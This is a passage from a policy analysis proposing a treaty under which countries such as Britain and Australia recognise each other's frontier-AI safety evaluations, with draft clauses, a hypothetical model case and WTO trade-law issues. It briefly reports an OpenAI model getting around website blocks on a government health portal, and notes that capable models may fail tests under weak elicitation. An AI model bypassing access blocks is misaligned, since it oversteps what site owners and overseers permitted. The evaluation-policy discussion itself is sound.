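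Smaller institutes can also catch errors that larger ones miss. The automated judges in the exercise on agents were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute with Kiswahili speakers can correct a bad score that a team in London might accept. This is a little like a "complementary industry" in a film treaty, because each partner has something the other lacks.

But Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the analysis tools. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, and the records don't show whether either country chose its role. The lead institute used its own instruments to score Kenya's tasks. Kenyan researchers may well have been able to do more, but the exercises don't prove that they could have repeated the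 evaluation themselves.

More governments are investing in evaluation, but none of the plans described here obliges a developer to hand over a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the European Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027 and that Canada plans to expand its institute. Singapore has proposed a basic set of safety tests and, eventually, a way to accredit evaluators.

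Skilled evaluators are of limited help before a model's release if they can't get access to it. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called Britain's ability to test frontier models before release "really, really unique", an ability it shared only with the United States, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. The following month, the White House showed how easily it could interrupt even that access. An institute in Seoul or Nairobi can contribute a lot to tests of open-weight models and of products already on sale. But to test the newest closed models, treaty countries with good evaluators and no frontier developers would still depend on companies and governments outside the treaty.

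### The decision that film treaties leave out

Even countries that trust each other enough to grant co-produced films national status still control what their cinemas may show. Australia's agreement with India contains the same exhibition clause as Britain's treaties with India and China.

Governments that sign film co-production treaties agree on who made a film and what benefits it should get, but each decides separately whether the film suits its own public. For AI, the corresponding decision is whether to let the public use a model. The fact that a film can be national in two countries therefore doesn't imply that a model approved in one should be approved in the other. An AI treaty that followed the film treaties' example could give a foreign evaluation some legal effect, but it would leave each government free to restrict the model.

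There are good reasons to keep accepting an evaluation separate from approving a model's release. Two governments can agree on how well a model hacks and still disagree about releasing it, if one has weaker networks to protect. Either could block the release without questioning the competence of the other's evaluators, just as Indian censors can ban a co-production without disputing that it is Indian.

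The exhibition clause, which leaves each country to make its own release decision, would protect countries less in AI than it does in film. If India bans a film, cinemas in Delhi can't show it, and its release in London does India little harm. If Australia bans a model that Britain allows, a criminal in Britain can still use it to attack an Australian hospital. People in Australia might also use it over the internet, or download it if the developer has published the weights.

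Film treaties also operate where somebody has the power to refuse a public showing, but often nobody has that power over the release of a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal for a mandatory American evaluation before release. CAISI would test the model but could not block it, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Like a film treaty, the proposal separates evaluation from release, but it leaves the release decision to the company. Belfield described a stricter system in which regulators could authorise release on the basis of independent tests, or demand more tests and safeguards first.

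A clause copied from a film treaty would preserve each country's existing powers over release but create no new ones. The EU could still use its emergency powers to keep a model off the market. Britain has no similar power and would have to pass a law to get one.

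## What a treaty on AI evaluations could say

Several recent proposals contain parts of a treaty on recognising AI evaluations, though no government has published a draft. The proposals mostly concern how to make tests comparable, and leave open what a government must do with a foreign result.

### Proposals so far

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers to discuss the risks of advanced models. Nine countries signed the resulting text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026): Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. An earlier version, published by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris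 call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists only six of the countries and notes that others can still join.

The signatories agree to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared standards, tools and methods. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardised format in a new public repository. A British report and a Japanese report might then list the number of attempts, the token budget and the state of the safeguards in the same order. That would make the British report easier for the Japanese government to use, but the government could still ignore it.

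Developers promise less, agreeing only to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now gives evaluators ten days with a model could presumably keep doing so.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement. Australia, South Korea and the EU did not sign either, and they are the ones with existing or planned rules that a foreign evaluation could help to satisfy. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed, but the European Commission enforces the EU's rules on frontier models. CeSIA's criticism is fair, though a common format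 for results would help a later treaty even if nobody can enforce it now.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for "recognition of credible assessments where requirements and methods are equivalent". Governments would first agree on test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and would hold joint testing exercises. Each government would still make the consequential decisions itself. Microsoft would benefit from fewer repeated tests, but it is also asking for a legal duty that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom now imposes.

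Its condition of equivalence would be hard to meet if governments took it literally. Britain has no testing requirement to compare with Australia's, and two institutes that use different methods may catch more dangers between them than two that use the same one. A more practical condition would be that the foreign test provides the information the domestic law requires, at least as reliably as a domestic test would.

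*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the University of Oxford, is the earliest of these proposals and the most specific about recognition. It suggests that UK AISI and the EU's AI Office might recognise each other's evaluation results, agree on who evaluates which systems, and start with a memorandum of understanding. It also argues that developers could use British tests of whether AI systems help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as evidence that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

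However, they would keep evaluations separate when the work requires sensitive information or deep access to a model, and their examples of joint evaluation concern models already on the market. This is a serious limit, because tests for biological weapons are sensitive and expensive to repeat. They also note that the AI Office is a regulator, while UK AISI handles companies' confidential information. A developer might share less with British testers if it expected the results to reach an authority that could fine it.

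In March 2025 recognition would have run in only one direction. UK AISI had by then evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none.

### Draft clauses

Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on AI safety on 25 May 2026. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries' institutes aim to share information and good testing practice, do joint research and support the international network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that they may exchange staff. Neither account mentions either country accepting the other's test results.

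The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations and does not authorise the sharing of classified information. Each country pays its own costs, and no court or outside body can settle a dispute. Institutes can cooperate well on those terms, but a developer could not rely on the memorandum to meet a legal requirement.

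The clauses below are an illustration of what a treaty between two countries could contain. Negotiators could reasonably choose different figures.

| Subject | Draft clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Competent authorities | Each state names an authority to run the treaty and an institute to test models. | Film |
| Covered risks | The treaty applies to any model that either state's law covers, and to the risks in an annex. The authorities review the annex every six months. | Chemicals, where a country can take part for some products only |
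| Joint evaluation status | An evaluation has joint status if both authorities approve the plan before testing and the report afterwards. Each institute interprets the results separately before they write the report. | Film; separate interpretation comes from Thurnherr and colleagues |
| Minimum contribution | Each institute does at least 20% of the testing work and runs at least one test of its own for each risk. | Film; the separate tests are new |
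| Domestic status | Each state counts a joint evaluation as an independent evaluation under its own law, for the version, risks and conditions in the report. | Film |
| Release decisions | Each state decides for itself whether people may use the model. | Film |
| Access to evidence | Both institutes can examine every transcript, log and setting. The developer can ask them to keep secrets out of the public report but cannot change their findings. | Film for shared access; the limit on developers is new |
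| Expiry and retesting | A finding that a model is safe enough lapses after six months, or earlier if the developer makes a change that the report names as significant. A finding of danger does not lapse. | New |
| Checks on evaluators | Every two years, experts from another country watch each institute carry out an evaluation. Each institute also rescores a random sample of the other's transcripts every year. | Chemicals and Common Criteria; the yearly rescoring is new |
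| Suspension | Either state can stop counting an evaluation immediately. It must give reasons within 14 days. | Aviation |
| Third countries | Any state whose institute passes the same checks can negotiate to join. Developers from all countries can use the treaty. | Chemicals |

The clause on domestic status would need support from domestic law, because in Britain and Australia a treaty does not change what companies must do unless Parliament legislates. British ministers can add a country to the list of film partners by order, and Australia could give its ministers a similar power in its planned AI law. The law could count evaluations by institutes in listed countries as independent, and ministers could then add Britain, and later Canada or Japan, without a new Act.

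At first only Australia would require evaluations, so Britain would need another reason to sign, which might be better access to models. Australia plans to require an independent evaluation. If its regulator could choose a joint team to do it, British testers would have a right to examine the model, which they don't have under British law. Developers could respond by keeping a model out of Australia, and Washington could object again, but UK AISI would no longer depend entirely on their goodwill.

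#### What counts as a contribution

The minimum share comes from the UK-India film treaty, but it applies to testing work instead of money. British officials learned in the early 2000s that producers could reach a financial minimum with legal and financing fees, and an institute could similarly reach one with meetings and administration.

Suppose a joint evaluation takes 1,000 staff-days, of which Britain provides 750 and Australia 250, or 25%. If 100 of Australia's days go on contracts and meetings, while all of Britain's go on testing, Australia does only 150 of the 900 days of testing. That is about 17%, which is too little for the evaluation to qualify.

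Even a real 20% share could add little if the Australians only ran British tests on British software, so the treaty also requires each institute to contribute its own test. For agreements among three or more countries, the minimum could fall to 10%, as the European film convention allows smaller shares for films with several partners. Kenya could then take part in an evaluation it could not afford to lead.

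The treaty must also cover disagreements between the institutes. Film authorities can refuse a film they disagree about, but evaluators need to find out why their results differ. The report should contain both opinions, and neither state should have to count it as a favourable evaluation until the institutes have explained the difference.

#### Which models and risks

Proposals for AI treaties usually begin by defining which models they cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed such proposals and found that most set a limit on the computing power used in training. The limits ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some researchers suggested revising the limit at least once a year, and others every couple of months.

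A recognition treaty doesn't regulate developers directly, so the countries don't have to agree on which models it should cover. It can cover whatever models each country's law covers. A joint evaluation of a model that only Australian law covered would count in Australia but have no legal effect in Britain.

The list of risks matters more, and hacking is probably the best one to start with, because both governments worry about it and evaluators can often check objectively whether a model got into a network. Biological weapons could follow once the two countries had agreed on how to protect the test questions. It would be premature to include the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, since METR doubts that current methods would reliably detect it.

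#### Evidence and suspension

Shared access to evidence resembles film co-producers' access to the master copy, except that each producer owns part of the film. An AI safety institute has only what the developer gives it. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to share model access as well as research, but an institute can share model access only if the developer allows it. The two governments should therefore require the developer to agree in writing, before the evaluation starts, that both institutes can see all the evidence.

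The countries would also have to agree on who else can see the evidence. Under the memorandum between Australia and Canada, a country that wants to pass on confidential material should first give the other reasonable notice. That suits research but is awkward for a regulator. If the Australian regulator restricted a model because of British transcripts, the developer might challenge the decision in court, and the regulator would need permission to show the judge the transcripts. The treaty could give that permission in advance for closed hearings.

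A country must be able to suspend its recognition of an evaluation without leaving the treaty. The Australia-Canada memorandum, like the UK-India film treaty, allows either country to end it with six months' notice, but that is too long to keep recognizing an evaluation that turns out to be wrong. Approved models should also lose their benefits when a treaty ends, although some films keep theirs. Film producers need that protection because they have already spent the money, whereas a developer can arrange another evaluation.

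### Data, assessment or decision

The draft lets a joint evaluation count, but in many cases only one country's institute will do the evaluation. A treaty could require Australia to accept a purely British evaluation, and that requirement could be written at three levels of strength.

| What Australia accepts | What it gives up | What it keeps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| British data | The right to make the developer repeat the same test | Its own scoring and interpretation, and the right to ask for other tests | Sensitive transcripts have to leave Britain |
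| British assessment | The right to reopen the findings without new evidence | Tests for other risks, and the release decision | A British error becomes an Australian one |
| British decision | The right to refuse the model because of the risks Britain considered | Emergency measures | Britain has no legal power to make such a decision |

Accepting data is the safest of the three, and chemical regulators have done it for decades. It would save Australia the cost of running tests, which is considerable when a model needs many long attempts on a simulated network, but Australia would still have to interpret the results.

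If Australia accepted the British assessment, it would save more time but would depend on British choices that are partly matters of judgement. Righetti, a researcher whose argument Scholefield and colleagues describe, holds that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test of that dangerous ability, but is not necessarily dangerous if it passes. A model that answers biology questions well might still be unable to guide an amateur through laboratory work. Righetti recommends tests whose results would clearly justify action, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs with the model's help get further than amateurs without it.

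Righetti may be too confident in failed tests, since weak elicitation can make a capable model fail. But the point about passing matters for a treaty, because two countries could accept the same score and still disagree about whether it reveals a danger. The evaluation report should therefore state what each test can and cannot establish.

Countries may also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they restrict it. Miotti and Wasil, whom Scholefield and colleagues also discuss, would make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety". If a joint evaluation were inconclusive, two countries could accept all of the evaluators' work and still make different decisions. A country following Righetti's assumption would let people use the model, while one following Miotti and Wasil would not.

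This is one good reason not to accept another country's release decision. Another is that evaluators don't claim they can support one. UK AISI said in 2024, in a passage that Scholefield and colleagues quote, that evaluations could not serve as "certification", meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. Tests have improved since then, but models have also become much more capable.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a stronger treaty than one based on recognition, in which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A shared decision would protect people better against a model that causes harm across borders, and developers could not look for a more lenient country. But UK AISI can't stop a release even in Britain, so governments would be giving an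 international body a power that some have not given their own institutes. A recognition treaty is less ambitious, and it would let institutes gain experience working together before governments considered giving them such power.

For now, a sensible treaty would have two levels of recognition. Each country would accept only the data from an evaluation the other did alone, but would also accept the assessment from a joint evaluation, which its own institute had helped to write. Each country would still make its own release decisions.

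### A hypothetical case: one model in Britain and Australia

In this invented example, Australia has passed its law by 2028, which requires an independent evaluation before release, and the treaty above is in force. An American developer plans to release a model called Wattle in both countries. The Australian law requires the developer to have Wattle tested for its ability to hack and to help with biological weapons.

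The developer sends one application to both authorities in February. They approve a plan under which the Australian institute leads the hacking tests and UK AISI leads the biology tests. Each also runs a smaller test of its own in the other's area. Both institutes get eight weeks with two versions of the model, the one the developer intends to sell and one without safeguards.

The table compares the work with two alternatives, one in which each country evaluates Wattle separately and one in which Australia accepts a British evaluation and only reviews it.

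| Staff-days | Separate evaluations | Joint evaluation | British evaluation, Australian review |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Australian institute, on the same risks | 500 | 250 | 40 |
| Australian institute, on local questions | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,060 | 760 | 600 |

The joint evaluation saves Australia 250 staff-days and Britain 50. If separate evaluations took six weeks each, one after the other, the developer would have to support evaluators for 12 weeks instead of the joint evaluation's eight. Simple recognition would save another 160 staff-days, but no second team would test the model.

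The 60 days of local work are for questions that the joint evaluation doesn't answer. OpenAI's model got around website blocks on a government health portal, so the Australian institute might give Wattle a research task on a copy of such a site and see whether the model respects the blocks. The institute might also check whether Wattle's safeguards work in languages that many Australians speak at home, such as Vietnamese and Arabic. The developer would still have all its other duties under Australian law, such as reporting incidents.

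#### The result

Wattle breaks into the institutes' simulated network in 6 of 20 attempts without safeguards and in none of 20 with them. The biology tests show no sign that it would give an amateur much help.

The evaluators have to interpret the 20 failures carefully, because a model that succeeded 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about 5% of such tests. They can therefore say that the safeguards greatly reduce the danger, but not that they remove it.

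Both authorities approve the report, and the developer has met the Australian requirement for an independent evaluation. The developer releases Wattle in Britain the same day, but the Australian regulator is worried about hospitals with old software. Assuming the law allows this, the regulator makes the developer give hospitals four weeks of early access so they can use Wattle to find and fix their own weaknesses before the public release. The evaluation still counts in full, even though Wattle reaches the Australian public a month later than the British.

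#### After an update

In June the developer decides to loosen Wattle's hacking filter because security professionals complain that it blocks legitimate work. The model's weights stay the same. The report classed any change to this filter as significant, so the finding that the safeguards work will not apply to the new version. The biology findings still apply, and so does the finding that Wattle can break into the network without safeguards. That last finding matters if a criminal steals the weights or gets round the filter.

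The developer tells both authorities before it makes the change. The institutes repeat only the hacking test with safeguards, which takes two weeks and 30 staff-days. This time Wattle succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts. If the filter had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 40 chance of all five successes falling in the second set, so the change has probably weakened the protection.

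Australia doesn't count the evaluation toward the new version, but it lets the developer keep selling the old one while working on a better filter. The developer can still release the new version in Britain unless Parliament has by then passed a law preventing it, so the treaty does not protect Australian hospitals from attackers who use the British version.

If the developer had trained Wattle further, the institutes would have needed to repeat most of the evaluation. They could not do this for every small change. Five developers that each made one significant update a month would need 60 retests a year. At 30 staff-days each, the retests would take 1,800 staff-days, or about eight people working full time. The evaluators therefore have to name only the changes that are likely to affect a finding, and accept that they will sometimes guess wrong.

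The arrangement also depends on the developer being honest about updates. Xinhua reports that Australia has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into AI cyber breaches, including one that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. Such penalties could reasonably apply to a developer that secretly changed a filter after an evaluation.

### What trade law would require

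Film co-production treaties are in tension with trade law. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to treat services and suppliers from every member at least as well as those from any other country. If Britain treats a film with an Indian co-producer as British, a producer from a country without a film treaty with Britain could ask for the same treatment.

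Governments dealt with this when they negotiated GATS. Before the agreement took effect in 1995, members could list measures they wanted to exempt from the rule. Canada and the EU, which then included Britain, listed their co-production treaties. Exemptions should in principle last no more than ten years, but Canada and the EU gave these no end date.

A country that wanted a new exemption for AI would need a waiver, which requires the support of three quarters of WTO members if they can't reach a consensus. It would probably be easier to design the treaty so that it doesn't need a waiver.

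Article VII of GATS lets a country recognise requirements that a service supplier has met in another country, without automatically doing the same for all other countries. Countries negotiating a recognition agreement must tell the WTO's services council before their talks become substantive, so that others can express interest. They must give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate either entry into the agreement or a similar one. They must not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised barrier to trade, and where appropriate they should base it on criteria that many countries have agreed.

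Under these conditions, Britain and Australia could still refuse a country such as India if its institute had not passed the checks on evaluators, but they would have difficulty justifying a refusal if it had. The international network's shared methods could provide the agreed criteria. The conditions would apply even if the deal were called a memorandum, because Article VII covers arrangements as well as formal agreements.

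Article VII was written for things like professional qualifications and licences, and it is unclear how it applies to tests of an AI model. A requirement that a developer must meet before offering its model to customers seems similar enough to a licence, but the tests assess the model, while the service supplier is the developer.

If the model counts as a product, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies instead. It covers goods, so it could apply to a robot or a computer sold with a model inside. WTO members have not settled whether downloaded software is a good or a service. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service.

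Article 6 of that agreement requires countries to accept foreign test results whenever possible, even if the procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. They can first consult on whether the foreign testers are competent and will remain so, and can limit acceptance to bodies the exporting country has designated. The article encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, but doesn't oblige them to conclude any.

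This idea of equivalence is more useful than Microsoft's because it is based on how much confidence a test gives rather than how evaluators run the test. Australia could accept a British hacking test that used a different simulated network, as long as the test was at least as likely as Australia's own to reveal a dangerous model.

The biggest difference from film treaties is who can benefit. A film treaty needs an exemption because it favours films from particular countries. A treaty on evaluations can cover models from any country, as the draft does, and base recognition only on who tested them and how well. American and Chinese developers could use it on the same terms as British ones. If Britain and Australia limited it to their own companies' models, they would reintroduce the discrimination that film treaties need an exemption for, and exclude most of the models that worry them.

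Secrecy could still cause a dispute. Suppose CAISI applied to join, and Britain and Australia refused because its benchmarks were classified and they couldn't check its work. The United States might call this discrimination. GATS lets a country withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security, so the United States could keep the benchmarks secret. But Article VII would not oblige Britain and Australia to recognise tests whose quality they couldn't judge.
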